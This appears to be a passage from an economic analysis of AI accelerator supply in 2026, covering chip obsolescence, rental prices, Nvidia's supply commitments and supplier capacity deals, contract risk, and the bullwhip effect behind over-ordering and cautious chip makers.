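### How fast an accelerator becomes obsolete

New generations of accelerators arrive about every two years, and suppliers claim very large gains. On its August call, Nvidia said that Vera Rubin delivers 30 times as much output per megawatt as its predecessor, Grace Blackwell Ultra, and cuts the cost per token (a unit of text that a model reads or writes) by a factor of 35. If gains like these applied to all work, a stored Blackwell chip would have become almost worthless when Vera Rubin began shipping that month.

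These are Nvidia's own figures, and the market puts a much smaller value on a new generation. On 7 September, a B200, from the newer Blackwell generation, rented for $6.75 an hour, about twice the $3.28 for an H100. These prices come from Ornn, a company that sells data on computing prices, as reported in the Korean news article *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026).

The rents above and the costs in Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference*, published the same day, imply that a B200 produces three to four times as many tokens per hour as an H100. The paper estimates that a million tokens from Llama-2-70B, an openly available model, cost $0.26 on a rented H100 and $0.16 on a rented B200, with both chips fully used. The H100's owner could still find customers because its rent was low enough to make up most of the difference in output.

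Old chips can be cheaper for some work. On gpt-oss-120b, a model that uses only a small part of its network for each token, Ornn puts the cost per million tokens at $0.12 on an A100, a chip announced in 2020, and $0.27 on an H100. The measurements come from different setups, so the exact ratio is doubtful. But demand for the A100 was strong in September 2026, when customers were renting 90 percent of the A100 capacity that Ornn tracks. That was up from 74 percent in March, even though the capacity on offer had grown by 13 percent and its price by 20 percent.

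How much a new generation of chips lowers the value of an old one depends on whether power or chips are scarce. If a developer has a fixed supply of electricity but can buy as many new chips as it likes, the power used by an old chip would be far better used by a new one. The old chip may then be worth less than the power it draws. If new chips are scarce and the site has spare power, running an old chip doesn't take power from a new one. The shift from a shortage of power to a shortage of chips in 2026 should therefore have raised the value of old accelerators, and it apparently did.

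### Accounting lifetimes and failures

Companies spread the cost of a machine over its expected useful life, which gives another estimate of how fast chips lose value. The $40,000 chip in the example loses about $6,700 a year over a six-year life, or about $13,300 a year over a three-year life. With interest, the idle cost is $9,900 or $16,500 a year, which gives a newsvendor ratio of 0.71 or 0.59.

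According to SemiAnalysis, financial analysts in late 2025 attacked any cloud company that assumed a six-year lifetime for its chips. The short seller Michael Burry accused large technology companies of inflating their profits by overstating chip lifetimes. Rents have risen since then, which weakens Burry's claim for chips from 2022 and 2023. It weakens the claim less for chips bought at 2026 prices, because those prices have much further to fall.

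Meta has decided to run some older data centres for longer, a decision CNAS connects with the shortage of memory. This also shows that a machine's useful life depends on how easily its owner can replace it. The evidence is weaker for accelerators, because older data centres probably contain mostly ordinary servers.

Accounting lifetimes are also a poor guide to how fast stored chips lose value. Companies normally start depreciating a machine when it goes into service, so a stored chip can lose value for months before the accounts show it. The loss may then appear all at once, as it did when Nvidia wrote down its stock of H20 chips after American export rules closed off their market in China.

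Chips also break, but if they fail independently, the number of failures is predictable enough to need only a small buffer. Suppose, for illustration, that 5 percent of a cluster's 100,000 accelerators fail each year. The owner needs about 5,000 replacements, with a standard deviation of only about 70 if failures are independent, so it can include them in its regular chip order. Spares matter more for a new design, because a shared fault could disable many machines at once. The high use of A100s in 2026 suggests that many chips last six years, although rental listings leave out the ones that didn't.

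### What older chips rent for

Rents are the best evidence on idle cost, because they reflect obsolescence and scarcity together. Whether H100 rents in spring 2026 were really above those of several years earlier, as CNAS found, depends on the starting date. The price history in SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* gives these ranges for one-year contracts, covering the middle half of prices:

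| Period | H100 rent per hour |
|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | $2.70–3.40 |
| Second quarter of 2024 | $2.20–2.50 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | $1.90–2.10 |
| October 2025 | $1.45–1.95 |
| January 2026 | $1.50–2.05 |
| April 2026 | $2.10–2.70 |

The rent in April 2026 was well above its level in late 2024, about the same as in mid-2024, and still below its level in 2023. The consultancy BCG describes a larger fall from the peak, from around $8 an hour in early 2024 to $2.64 in April 2026, probably because it used short-term prices. Any rise in rent is surprising for a chip more than three years old. According to SemiAnalysis, some customers renewed H100 contracts at exactly the rate they had agreed two or three years earlier, so the owners of those chips were earning as much from them as before.

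According to SemiAnalysis, H100 rents rose even though many people expected them to fall when Blackwell chips arrived, since those chips did the same work more cheaply. Use of AI grew faster than the new supply. Then the price of memory jumped, server makers raised their own prices by even more, and some cloud companies postponed or dropped new clusters, so existing H100s became more valuable because their replacements were expensive and late.

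Prices have moved in both directions since the summer. Ornn's September figure for an H100 was $3.28, up 22 percent from a month earlier. The October transaction price was lower, at $2.74, but the median advertised price that week was $3.53. Because these measures differ so much, a 20 percent change in a month may mean little.

The newest reports disagree more sharply. At the end of November, The Information described a sudden oversupply. According to the newsletter writer Parekh (2026), in *AI*, SpaceX had cut its rent for Blackwell chips from $15.50 an hour to about $11, and Anthropic was returning chips. A few days later, a Chinese market report, 中财网's *AI核心指标尚未亮红灯 GPU租赁需求韧性超预期* (2026), found rents generally stable or rising. It quoted Ornn's price for a B200 at $8.92 an hour, up from $6.38 three months before, while SemiAnalysis recorded only a mild increase.

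These reports may describe different parts of the market. SpaceX's reduced rent was still above Ornn's price, so the cut may have corrected an unusually high price while the average kept rising. Scarcity still seems to have been holding up the value of older chips in early December, though this is less certain than it was in the summer.

Prices in longer contracts suggest how long the market expects this to last. In October, Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said a gigawatt of AI infrastructure could earn $40 billion a year, or $40 million per megawatt. *Adding It Up*, from the research newsletter Cape Fear Advisors (2026), found that price only in contracts of three to six months. Three-year contracts paid a little over $20 million per megawatt a year, and five-year contracts paid $9.7 million to $18.7 million. Spread over five years, building the capacity cost $8.6 million to $11.4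 million per megawatt a year, about what the lowest-priced five-year contract paid.

Part of the discount reflects the security of a long contract, which helps a cloud company borrow. Some of the five-year deals may also predate the rise in rents. But the gap is so large that buyers and sellers presumably also expect scarcity to fade. Ornn's estimates for B200 contracts show a similar pattern. The one-year rent is 98 percent of the one-month rent, but the rent implied for the fourth and fifth years is only 31 percent of the one-month rent, equivalent to a fall of about 25 percent a year. The estimates imply falls of 17 percent a year for the H100 and 7 percent for the A100, which has already lost most of its value. These figures come from Ornn's analysts, and nobody is obliged to trade at them.

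### Boxed chips or spare machines

High rents also change the newsvendor calculation, because an owner can rent out surplus chips in a running cluster. If the owner can earn $12,000 a year from a chip after paying for power and space, the idle cost falls from $16,000 to $4,000 and the ratio rises from 0.60 to 0.86. Renting out spare chips therefore justifies as large a buffer as strong resale prices would, provided the owner can get the chips back when it needs them.

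At recent rents, a surplus chip would make a profit in its first year. The Chinese report puts the time needed to recover a chip's cost at about nine months. At $8.92 an hour, that implies a cost of about $59,000, and a full year's rent would bring in $78,000. Co would therefore be negative, and under the rule, the developer would buy as many chips as supply and money allowed.

If a site has power and space available, a developer that leaves a chip in its box for nine months gives up rent roughly equal to the price of another chip. It should install the chip and use it for work that can stop at short notice, so that the chip is available in an emergency or a sudden surge in customers.

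Boxed chips make sense when the owner can't run them yet but soon will. A developer opening a building in six months can take delivery early if it fears that chips ordered for the opening will arrive late. It loses no rent by storing the chips, because they have nowhere to run until then. By Ornn's estimates, a B200 would lose little value in that time, and the main cost would be interest. Boxed chips also suit this risk because the developer usually learns of a late delivery weeks or months ahead, which leaves time to install the stored chips. Storing chips for several years is much harder to justify, because they are expected to lose about 25 percent of their value a year.

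Many owners evidently fail to find other work for their spare machines. BCG cites an estimate that some companies outside the leading AI developers use as little as 5 percent of their clusters' capacity. Companies that have reserved too much capacity can often sell it only to the company that supplied it. A frontier developer is better placed because it can nearly always give spare machines to its own researchers. The return on that work is uncertain, but the developer doesn't need to find an outside customer and can take the machines back the same day.

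### If the shortage ends

A buffer sized for a shortage becomes too large when the shortage ends, because several of the numbers used to calculate it change together. Suppose the lead time in the example falls from four quarters to two, and its standard deviation from 1 quarter to 0.25. The standard deviation of the shortfall then drops from about 10,800 chips to 3,800. If resale values fall too, the idle cost returns to $16,000 per chip per year and the ratio to 0.60. The right buffer is then about 1,000 chips, compared with 11,500 during the shortage. A developer still holding the larger buffer would have 10,500 surplus chips and lose about $168 million on them in a year.

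This weakens the case for the higher ratio even while the shortage lasts. A developer should judge the cost of a surplus by what chips will be worth if it turns out not to need them. Other developers will probably have a surplus then too and be trying to sell or rent it out, so today's rents are a misleading guide. Such a sell-off might begin with AI startups looking for tenants, like those The Information described. If the idle cost is $4,000 at current prices but $16,000 whenever the developer has a surplus, the correct ratio is 0.60.

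Once chips are easy to buy, a developer may do better to hold powered space and buy chips only when it needs them. Huang's figure of $60 billion for a gigawatt includes about $40 billion for Nvidia's equipment, which works out to $8 billion a year if the equipment lasts five years. The other $20 billion, spread over the 20 years that Nvidia expects to use its Portsmouth site, comes to $1 billion a year. The real difference is smaller, since some of the $20 billion pays for equipment that wears out sooner, but an empty site is still much cheaper to hold than a full one, and its owner can fill it with the newest chips. If chip production overtakes the industry's ability to install chips, a possibility the Chinese report raises, powered space would be scarce again and uninstalled chips would be the worst purchase.

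## Reserving future production instead of storing chips

At the end of July 2026, Nvidia held $31.6 billion of inventory and had promised to buy another $279 billion of components and factory capacity, according to its *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2027 Results*. Contracts therefore made up about 90 percent of the supply it had secured.

A buyer might prefer a contract for future delivery because it can cost less than storing a chip. Storing the $40,000 accelerator from the newsvendor example for a year costs $16,000 in lost value and interest. If the buyer instead orders one at the same price for delivery in a year and pays a 20 percent deposit, interest on the $8,000 comes to $640, and the chip is new when it arrives. If the buyer turns out not to need it and prices have fallen to $27,200 by then, the buyer also loses $12,800 on the resale. The total of $13,440 is still less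 than the cost of storage. But the buyer has no chip to install during the year, and in a shortage suppliers can demand a larger deposit or a higher price.

### How each contract divides the risk

The table gives the usual terms of the main contracts. Individual deals differ, and companies rarely publish the details.

| Contract | When the buyer pays | Who loses if demand falls | If the supplier is late |
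|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase commitment: a binding promise to buy future output or capacity | Mostly on delivery | The buyer, who must still take the goods | The buyer keeps its money but lacks the goods |
| Prepayment: a deposit that reserves capacity | Months or years before delivery | The buyer, who may forfeit the deposit | The buyer has neither its money nor the goods |
| Investment in a supplier's factory lines | During construction | Both, since the lines may have no other customer | The buyer waits, with little chance of moving elsewhere |
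| Multi-year cloud contract | In instalments once the machines run | The customer, until the contract ends | Payments usually start late too |
| Take-or-pay contract: the buyer pays for agreed capacity whether or not it uses it | On an agreed schedule | The buyer up to the agreed minimum, the seller beyond it | Payments usually start when the capacity is ready |

Companies often combine these terms. A deposit usually counts towards later purchases, and many cloud contracts require the customer to pay for reserved machines even if it doesn't use them.

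Nvidia relies most on purchase commitments. In its *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations*, part of its annual report for the fiscal year that ended in January 2026, Nvidia says manufacturing lead times for some products have exceeded twelve months, so it may place orders it cannot cancel, pay premiums and put down deposits. It also lists cancelled or postponed customer orders among the events that could leave it with too much stock. Nvidia could therefore have to honor its orders with suppliers even if its customers back out of theirs.

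Prepaying adds a financing cost. A buyer that pays a deposit in October 2026 for capacity that opens in early 2028 waits about 15 months for the first delivery. At the 8 percent interest rate used in the earlier example, each $1 billion of deposit costs about $100 million over that time. The buyer could also lose the deposit if the supplier went bankrupt. But the deposit lets the supplier borrow less to build, which may persuade it to expand when it otherwise wouldn't.

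Compensation for late delivery rarely makes up for the delay. A contract that paid 5 percent of the price of a late $40,000 accelerator would give the buyer $2,000. The missing chip in the earlier example cost $24,000 in lost profit over a year, so even a three-month delay would cost $6,000. A developer that needs chips by a certain date should therefore give more weight to the supplier's delivery record and spare capacity than to the penalty clause.

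### Nvidia's supply commitments

Nvidia's commitments have grown much faster than its sales.

| End of quarter | Supply commitments | Inventory | Revenue in the quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | $50.3 billion | $19.8 billion | $57.0 billion |
| January 2026 | $95.2 billion | $21.4 billion | $68.1 billion |
| April 2026 | $119 billion | $25.8 billion | $81.6 billion |
| July 2026 | $279 billion | $31.6 billion | $96.2 billion |

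Commitments rose more than fivefold in nine months, while quarterly revenue rose by about 70 percent. Commitments were already growing before then. Alpha Spread, a website that summarises company results, puts their increase in the October 2025 quarter at 63 percent, which implies that they stood at about $31 billion when the quarter began.

The January and July figures seem to measure the same thing under different labels. Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Fourth Quarter and Fiscal 2026 Results* labels the January figure "total supply-related commitments", while the July figure is labelled "supply and capacity". Both documents list inventory separately. July's table covers only future commitments, so it presumably excludes deposits Nvidia has already paid.

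Most of the $160 billion increase in Nvidia's supply commitments between April and July was for memory. The Korean news report *엔비디아, 공급망 확보 약정 386조원…"주로 메모리 조달"* (정, 2026) attributes the commitments mainly to long-term contracts with Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron. A rival that wants more high-bandwidth memory has to buy it from the same three companies.

Part of the increase probably reflects higher prices rather than more memory. On the August earnings call, Colette Kress said that memory prices had risen more than Nvidia expected and would rise further in 2027. She forecast that the company's gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, would fall from 75 percent to between 71 and 72 percent by the end of the fiscal year. Nvidia's price increases would only take effect in the following quarter. Its contracts evidently did not fix the old prices for everything it needed,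 so a reservation of this kind may protect a buyer from shortages but not from higher prices.

The due dates of the commitments suggest that Nvidia has planned mainly for the period to the end of fiscal 2029. Of the $279 billion, $92 billion was due in the six months to January 2027, $87 billion in fiscal 2028 and $88 billion in fiscal 2029. Only $12 billion was due later.

Nvidia's sales in those first six months should cost about $66 billion to produce, judging by its revenue, November forecast and expected margins. It had therefore committed to at least $26 billion more than those sales required, presumably for parts it would use the following year. By contrast, July's commitments for fiscal 2028 cover less than half of that year's production costs, which will be roughly $200 billion if revenue grows 75 percent. Kress told analysts that the commitments gave her confidence in the growth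 forecast. They are probably mostly for the scarcest parts, which Nvidia has to reserve first, but it still had a great deal left to buy.

### What the $390 billion covers

In November, news outlets reported a new figure of $390 billion for Nvidia. Schilling, in *NVIDIA verdoppelt Umsatz und Gewinn*, calls it "Lieferverpflichtungen", or supply commitments. If that is what it measures, Nvidia's supply commitments rose by $111 billion in one quarter, from $279 billion in July. Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, calls the same figure just "commitments" and gives $540 billion as the total for suppliers and customers together.

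In its July accounts, Nvidia listed $87 billion of its own cloud contracts, leases, equity investments and capital spending on top of the $279 billion, for a total of $366 billion. It also listed $56 billion of agreements with AI clouds and leases that it expected to pass on to other companies, and up to $108.5 billion of guarantees.

If the $390 billion is for supply alone, the other commitments in November's $540 billion total come to $150 billion, which fits well with the matching $143 billion in July, without guarantees. It is just as plausible that the $390 billion is an updated version of the earlier $366 billion, and that the larger total went from about $530 billion, with guarantees, to $540 billion. In that case, supply commitments would be only about $300 billion if the other items had stayed the same.

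Schilling's label suggests that the larger amount for supply, $90 billion, is correct, but a headline is weak evidence. Nvidia itself published July's figure of $279 billion with a breakdown by year, so that figure is a safer basis for comparison.

Loose labels have caused other confusion. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia amassed $530 billion in financial guarantees to corner the AI market* treats the whole July total as guarantees, when only about a fifth of it was. Citing SemiAnalysis, it also says supply commitments rose by almost $250 billion in one quarter, but Nvidia's own figures show a rise of $160 billion.

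### What is in the inventory

Without new deliveries, Nvidia's $31.6 billion inventory would last about four months at the July quarter's cost of sales. *Nvidia's inventory build shifts upstream as memory costs bite* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that raw materials and work in process made up 78 percent of the total, up from 42 percent a year earlier.

That leaves about $7 billion of finished products, or less than four weeks of sales at cost. Nvidia has good reason to keep the rest unfinished, because it can put a memory stack into whichever accelerator sells best, while a finished accelerator starts to lose value when the next one arrives. The shift away from finished goods also coincided with preparations for Vera Rubin, so their share may rise again once production settles down. For now, Nvidia does not have a large reserve of finished chips for customers to draw on in an emergency.

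### Paying for a supplier's new capacity

Reserving production at an existing factory works only if the factory has unreserved capacity. In October 2026, Nvidia announced agreements with six suppliers that would expand their factories. *英伟达携手六大供应链伙伴扩产* (杨, 2026) gives the terms and dates. Three of the six make substrates, the small layered boards that sit beneath a packaged chip and connect it to the main circuit board. Nvidia wants 2.5 times its current substrate capacity within three years.

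| Supplier | What it will provide | Payment or agreement | New capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ibiden | Substrates from Japan | Prepayment of several billion dollars | From early 2028 |
| Samsung Electro-Mechanics | Substrates from South Korea | Joint investment | Existing lines at once, expansion by 2028 |
| Unimicron | Substrates from Taiwan | Capacity reservation | From the second quarter of 2027, complete in mid-2028 |
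| Amkor | Advanced packaging in South Korea | $1.3 billion agreement | By the end of 2028 |
| KYEC | Chip testing in the United States | $1.1 billion prepayment | From April 2027 |
| SPIL | Optical parts for networking, from Taiwan | Expansion plan | By mid-2027, doubling again by the end of 2028 |

The Amkor deal followed a $1.5 billion prepayment in July for packaging and testing in Arizona (Stanciuc, *Nvidia commits $1.5B to Amkor to expand US chip packaging*, 2026). Amkor values the two together at about $3 billion, according to 金融界's *AI智能体狂潮传导至先进封装! 英伟达加码Amkor(AMKR.US)产能，30亿美元合作打开增长空间* (2026).

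Nvidia's deal with Samsung Electro-Mechanics is the clearest case of a buyer paying for a supplier's production lines. Evertiq's *Nvidia and Samsung Electro-Mechanics co-invest in ABF substrate capacity* (2026) reports that the two companies will invest together in lines dedicated to Nvidia, under a multi-year agreement that covers substrates for both AI processors and network switches. If Nvidia's sales fell, it would have paid for machines it didn't need, and the supplier would own a factory arranged around one customer. Each company therefore has a reason to keep the other in business, which makes such a deal harder to abandon than an ordinary order. The deal also makes it harder for Nvidia to switch to a cheaper supplier.

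In November, Nvidia announced a similar agreement with Kinsus, a Taiwanese substrate maker. Kinsus plans to increase its dedicated capacity for Nvidia to more than 3.5 times the current level. Production should start in the second half of 2027, and the full capacity should be ready in the third quarter of 2028.

None of this will relieve the shortage of early 2027. Most of the new capacity arrives between mid-2027 and late 2028, and any construction delay would push it back. Unimicron's schedule is surprisingly quick for a company whose chairman complains of 30-month waits for equipment. It probably ordered the machines well before it signed with Nvidia. If so, Nvidia reserved part of an expansion already under way.

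The amounts are small compared with the $279 billion. The three payments with exact figures, to Amkor and KYEC, total $3.9 billion, or about 1.4 percent of it. But substrates, like circuit boards, are cheap parts, and without them far more expensive parts would sit idle.

Tom's Hardware argues that Nvidia's purchasing denies its rivals enough capacity at TSMC and other manufacturers. This argument is more convincing for existing production lines than for new ones. When Nvidia takes substrates from a line that is already running, another customer goes without. A factory that would not exist without Nvidia's money takes less from rivals, although its builder still competes with others for equipment and skilled workers. Rivals can also make their own deals. Wang (2026) reports in *AMD, Nvidia target substrate capacity amid 4x expansion constraints* that AMD has invested in suppliers' capacity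 for substrates, packaging and testing.

### Amazon's two million GPUs

Nvidia's customers also reserve supply. Amazon agreed to deploy two million GPUs in its cloud arm, AWS, which should have them all by July 2028. That averages 250,000 a quarter.

Nvidia did not give a price for Amazon's two million GPUs, but its forecast for the Portsmouth campus allows a rough estimate. Nvidia expects 1.5 million GPUs and related equipment there to bring in $150 billion to $200 billion. At the same rate, Amazon's order would cost $200 billion to $267 billion. The true figure is probably lower, because some of the GPUs may be older models and a customer of Amazon's size can negotiate.

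At the margins Nvidia expects for fiscal 2028, production would cost it $55 billion to $73 billion, or a fifth to a quarter of July's supply commitments. Plans like Amazon's help explain why Nvidia is willing to promise so much to its suppliers.

It is unclear whether Amazon has made an equally firm promise. Kress called the plan a deployment and did not mention a minimum purchase or a penalty for cancelling. If Amazon can reduce the number, Nvidia could be left with parts for machines that nobody has agreed to take. If Nvidia is late, Amazon would have to rely longer on its older machines or on the chips it designs itself, and a frontier developer's cloud contract with Amazon might start late.

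Nvidia has also given certain large customers with strong credit longer to pay for orders that run over several quarters, which raised its average wait for payment from 45 to 60 days in the July quarter. Customers owed it $63.1 billion at the end of that quarter. Nvidia pays some suppliers a year or more before they deliver and collects from some customers months after it ships, and a chip designer without its cash could hardly do both.

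### Take-or-pay contracts for neoclouds

Nvidia has promised to buy computing power from neoclouds, which are its own customers. Lenders normally finance a data centre only after one tenant commits to renting it for years, but a neocloud that accepts such a tenant has no capacity left for anyone else. Under the arrangement Kress described in August, Nvidia makes a take-or-pay commitment for part of the capacity, which guarantees the neocloud a minimum revenue. In exchange, Nvidia receives a share of the revenue above that minimum.

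Suppose Nvidia guarantees a neocloud $400 million a year in revenue and takes a fifth of anything above that. These terms are invented, since Nvidia has not published the real ones. If the neocloud earns $1 billion from customers, Nvidia receives $120 million. If it earns only $250 million, Nvidia pays the missing $150 million. If the neocloud has no customers, Nvidia owes the full $400 million but could use the machines itself. Nvidia already rents computing power for its own research, under cloud contracts that came to $29 billion in July.

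The neocloud still loses if its revenue falls from $1 billion to $400 million, but its lenders know that revenue won't fall below that. Nvidia's July accounts list $36 billion of agreements with AI clouds, with the first $6 billion due in fiscal 2028. That total excludes other support for AI developers through investments and guarantees.

The weakness of the arrangement is that Nvidia would have to pay when demand for computing was low, when it would also be selling fewer chips and still buying the memory it had promised to take. Kress pointed out that other customers can use the same machines. That helps if one neocloud is badly run, but much less if rents are falling everywhere.

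### A buyer without enough reserved capacity

Even a well-funded company can lose chips by reserving too little manufacturing capacity. The capacity shortage that CNAS describes left Google with about a quarter fewer TPUs than the four million analysts had expected in 2026.

A shortage of packaging capacity probably kept Google from getting the missing million chips, which it could have afforded. Late in the process, paying more could secure capacity only if another chip designer gave some up or TSMC expanded. A company in this position needed to reserve capacity in 2025, when it knew much less about how many chips it would want.

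The comparison with Nvidia is imperfect, because Nvidia couldn't get all the capacity it wanted either, and Google's four million was only an analysts' forecast that may have been too optimistic. Still, Nvidia's large existing reservation was very valuable. The company sold less than it could have, but it doubled its revenue in a year.

### The H20 write-down

A reservation becomes a liability when the buyer can no longer sell what it ordered. Nvidia designed the H20, a less powerful accelerator, for Chinese customers under earlier US export rules. In April 2025, the US government told Nvidia it would need a licence to export the chip to China. Nvidia lost the market for the H20 even though factories could still make it.

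Nvidia recorded a $4.5 billion charge that quarter, about a tenth of its revenue, for H20 stock it held and purchases it had committed to. Its suppliers had done nothing wrong, so Nvidia bore the loss. It recovered very little. The government granted some licences in August, which led to about $60 million of sales, and Nvidia reversed $180 million of the charge.

Smaller losses of this kind are routine. In fiscal 2026, write-downs of inventory and excess orders cost Nvidia $5.6 billion, or 2.6 percent of revenue, after subtracting sales of items it had already written down. The year before, without an H20 ban, they cost $3 billion, or 2.3 percent. Such losses are part of the cost of reserving supply before demand is certain, and Nvidia has clearly been willing to accept them.

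The potential losses are now much larger. If a tenth of July's commitments went unused, Nvidia would lose up to $28 billion. That is less than half of its operating income for the July quarter, so Nvidia could survive the loss fairly easily, but a frontier developer with the same obligations and no profits might not.

How much Nvidia could recover would depend on what it had ordered. Other accelerators could use much of the memory, and other companies would want it while the shortage lasted. But substrates made for one Nvidia product have few other uses.

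### Priority in a shortage and protection from a stoppage

A reservation entitles the buyer to part of a factory's output, so it has value only if the factory produces something. Suppose a factory processes 10,000 wafers a month. One buyer has reserved 6,000, others have reserved 3,000, and companies without contracts want another 5,000. Assume that if output falls, the factory cuts all reserved orders by the same proportion.

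| Factory output | Delivered to the buyer with 6,000 reserved | Left for companies without contracts |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 wafers | 6,000 | 1,000 |
| 5,000 wafers | 3,333 | 0 |
| 0 wafers | 0 | 0 |

In an ordinary shortage, the buyer whose reservation comes first gets everything it ordered, while companies without contracts get a fifth of what they want. The reservation still keeps that buyer ahead of them when output halves, but gives it no advantage if the factory stops production.

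The buyer may not receive compensation if the supplier fails to deliver, because supply contracts commonly contain a force majeure clause. This clause excuses the supplier when an event beyond its control, such as an earthquake or a government order, prevents delivery. The buyer might get its deposit back, but it could not buy the chips elsewhere because no other factory makes them.

A stoppage at one supplier would not necessarily release the buyer from its contracts with the others. If TSMC stopped making logic wafers, Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron could still produce the memory that Nvidia had agreed to buy. Nvidia would probably have to accept and pay for it, even with no processors to attach it to. A buyer that reserves more of one component could therefore lose more if production of another stops.

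New suppliers elsewhere reduce this risk for some steps. Amkor's plants in Arizona and South Korea could keep packaging chips if an earthquake closed packaging lines in Taiwan, and KYEC's American site could keep testing them. But these sites would need finished wafers. Until another factory can make those in large numbers, Nvidia's only protection against a halt at TSMC is the wafers it has in stock, the wafers being packaged, and less than four weeks' worth of finished products.

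## Why shortages lead to over-ordering and cautious suppliers

A buyer that fears a shortage can protect itself by reserving production early or by ordering more than it needs. Suppliers know this, so they assume that orders exceed real demand and build less capacity than those orders seem to justify. Both habits help explain the shortage of 2026, and researchers described them long before the AI boom.

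### The bullwhip effect

Suppose a server maker sells 100 accelerators a month and keeps five months of expected sales in stock or on order. Sales rise to 110, and the company expects them to stay there. It now wants 550 instead of 500, so it orders 160: 110 to replace what it sold and 50 to enlarge the stock. If its supplier follows the same rule and takes 160 as the new normal, the supplier orders 460 from the next company up the chain. A month later sales are still 110, so the server maker orders only 110. The supplier now has far too much stock and orders nothing.

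This growth in the swings is the bullwhip effect. The standard account is *Information Distortion in a Supply Chain* (Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang, 1997), which showed that even sensible companies would produce such swings. Earlier experimenters had attributed them to muddled thinking, such as players in a supply-chain game forgetting what they had already ordered. The paper identified four causes: buyers revise their forecasts after each change in sales, group their orders into batches, stock up when prices are low, and exaggerate their needs when they expect rationing.

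For the first cause, they derived a formula. Let ρ, a number between 0 and 1, measure how strongly one period's demand carries over into the next, and let v be the number of periods between order and delivery. Then:

variance of orders ÷ variance of sales = 1 + 2ρ(1 − ρ^(v+1))(1 − ρ^(v+2)) ÷ (1 − ρ)

If ρ is 0.8, orders have about 1.6 times the variance of sales when delivery is immediate and about 5 times when it takes four periods. Accelerators have long lead times and demand for them rises in long runs, so both conditions for a strong bullwhip effect are present.

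### Ordering more than one needs

Rationing distorts orders even when buyers' needs haven't changed. Suppose three buyers each need 100 chips, but the supplier has only 150 and fills the same fraction of every order.

| Orders from A, B and C | A receives | B and C each receive | Demand the supplier sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 100, 100 | 50 | 50 | 300 |
| 200, 100, 100 | 75 | 37.5 | 400 |
| 200, 200, 200 | 50 | 50 | 600 |

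Buyer A gains 25 chips by doubling its order, at the expense of the other two. Once all three have doubled, each receives as many chips as it did at the start, but none can safely go back to ordering only what it needs. A buyer that ordered 100 again would receive only 30. If the other two kept ordering 200 each, a buyer would have to order 800 to get the 100 chips it needs.

Buyers limit their orders because they might receive everything they ask for. Lee and colleagues modelled this by making the factory's output uncertain, so each buyer weighs a larger share in a shortage against unwanted stock if output is high. They proved that buyers still order at least as much as the newsvendor rule recommends, and usually more. The supplier can't tell from the orders alone how much of the demand is real.

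*Behavioral Causes of Demand Amplification in Supply* traces the idea to an economist named Mitchell, who described it among retailers in 1924. *The Bullwhip Effect in Supply Chains* (1997), by Lee and colleagues, collects later cases. In the 1980s, computer companies that feared a shortage of DRAM placed the same order with several suppliers, bought from whichever delivered first and cancelled the rest. Hewlett-Packard once rationed a popular laser printer and couldn't tell real orders from phantom ones. When it lifted the limits, many resellers cancelled, and the surplus stock and unneeded capacity cost the company millions of dollars.

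These cases may be unusually bad. In *Ration Gaming and the Bullwhip Effect*, Bray, Huo and Yao (2019) measured over-ordering in a chain of 73 stores with one supplier, using records of 3,251 products over 1,370 days. When the supplier ran low, the stores rushed to build private stocks, which raised their measures of the bullwhip effect by a modest 6 to 19 percent. The effect could well be larger for AI chips, which take longer to restock than shop goods that usually arrive within days or weeks.

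### Car chips, memory and the missing factories

Car makers cancelled chip orders early in the COVID-19 pandemic because they expected a slump. When sales recovered, chip makers had already given the capacity to other customers, and cars worth tens of thousands of dollars sat unfinished because they lacked chips worth a few dollars. CNAS puts the cost to the industry at an estimated $210 billion in 2021. That figure is the consultancy AlixPartners' September 2021 forecast of lost revenue, so the lost profit was much smaller.

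Chip makers expanded too much in response. Many customers had booked the same chips twice to be sure of getting them, and the chip makers ended up with spare capacity and heavy losses.

The memory industry has been through this many times. When prices are high, producers all invest at once, and the new capacity arrives years later, often after demand has weakened. CNAS counts more than 20 significant memory makers in the 1990s and three main ones today. Those three, Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, survived the gluts that ruined their competitors, so they have good reason to doubt that a boom will last.

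After the last glut, TSMC and the large memory makers invested less in 2023 and 2024 than they had in 2022, even though ChatGPT's release in late 2022 had set off a surge in spending on AI. The memory makers were losing money at the time. A new fab takes years to build, so many of the fabs the industry lacked in 2026 were ones it had decided not to start in those two years.

The AI boom may have deepened the slump. Tunguz (2026) argues in *The AI Bullwhip* that buyers in 2023 spent so much on GPUs that they neglected other parts. In his account, shortages then spread to memory and flash storage in 2024 and 2025, ordinary processors in late 2025, and hard disks in 2026. Tunguz is a venture capitalist and his sequence may be too tidy, but his account fits the memory makers' losses.

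The low investment was understandable at the time. Managers planning TSMC's factories in 2023 had little reason to stake the company on AI accelerators, which still brought in less than a fifth of its revenue in 2025. Spending at the 2022 level would have eased the shortage but probably not prevented it, because the output of AI compute was more than tripling each year.

### TSMC's fear of false demand

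On TSMC's January 2026 earnings call, an analyst asked C. C. Wei about fears of an AI bubble, and Wei replied that he was "very nervous" too. TSMC was about to invest $52 billion to $56 billion in one year, after investing $101 billion over the previous three. Wei said that careless spending on that scale would be a "big disaster".

Wei had spent three or four months checking with the cloud companies that buy from his direct customers, the chip designers. The cloud companies showed him evidence that AI was helping their businesses, and he concluded from their finances that they were "very rich". When he asked about electricity, they said they had started planning for it five or six years earlier and that the bottleneck was TSMC's silicon.

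By July he was more confident but still discounted what customers told him. On TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), he said he believed each customer was trying to tell him the truth, but "all the truth together is not a truth". For example, if three cloud companies each expect to win half of the same market, their honest forecasts add up to one and a half times its size. TSMC therefore also checks the progress of data centres, down to the racks, to make sure that its chips won't end up in storage.

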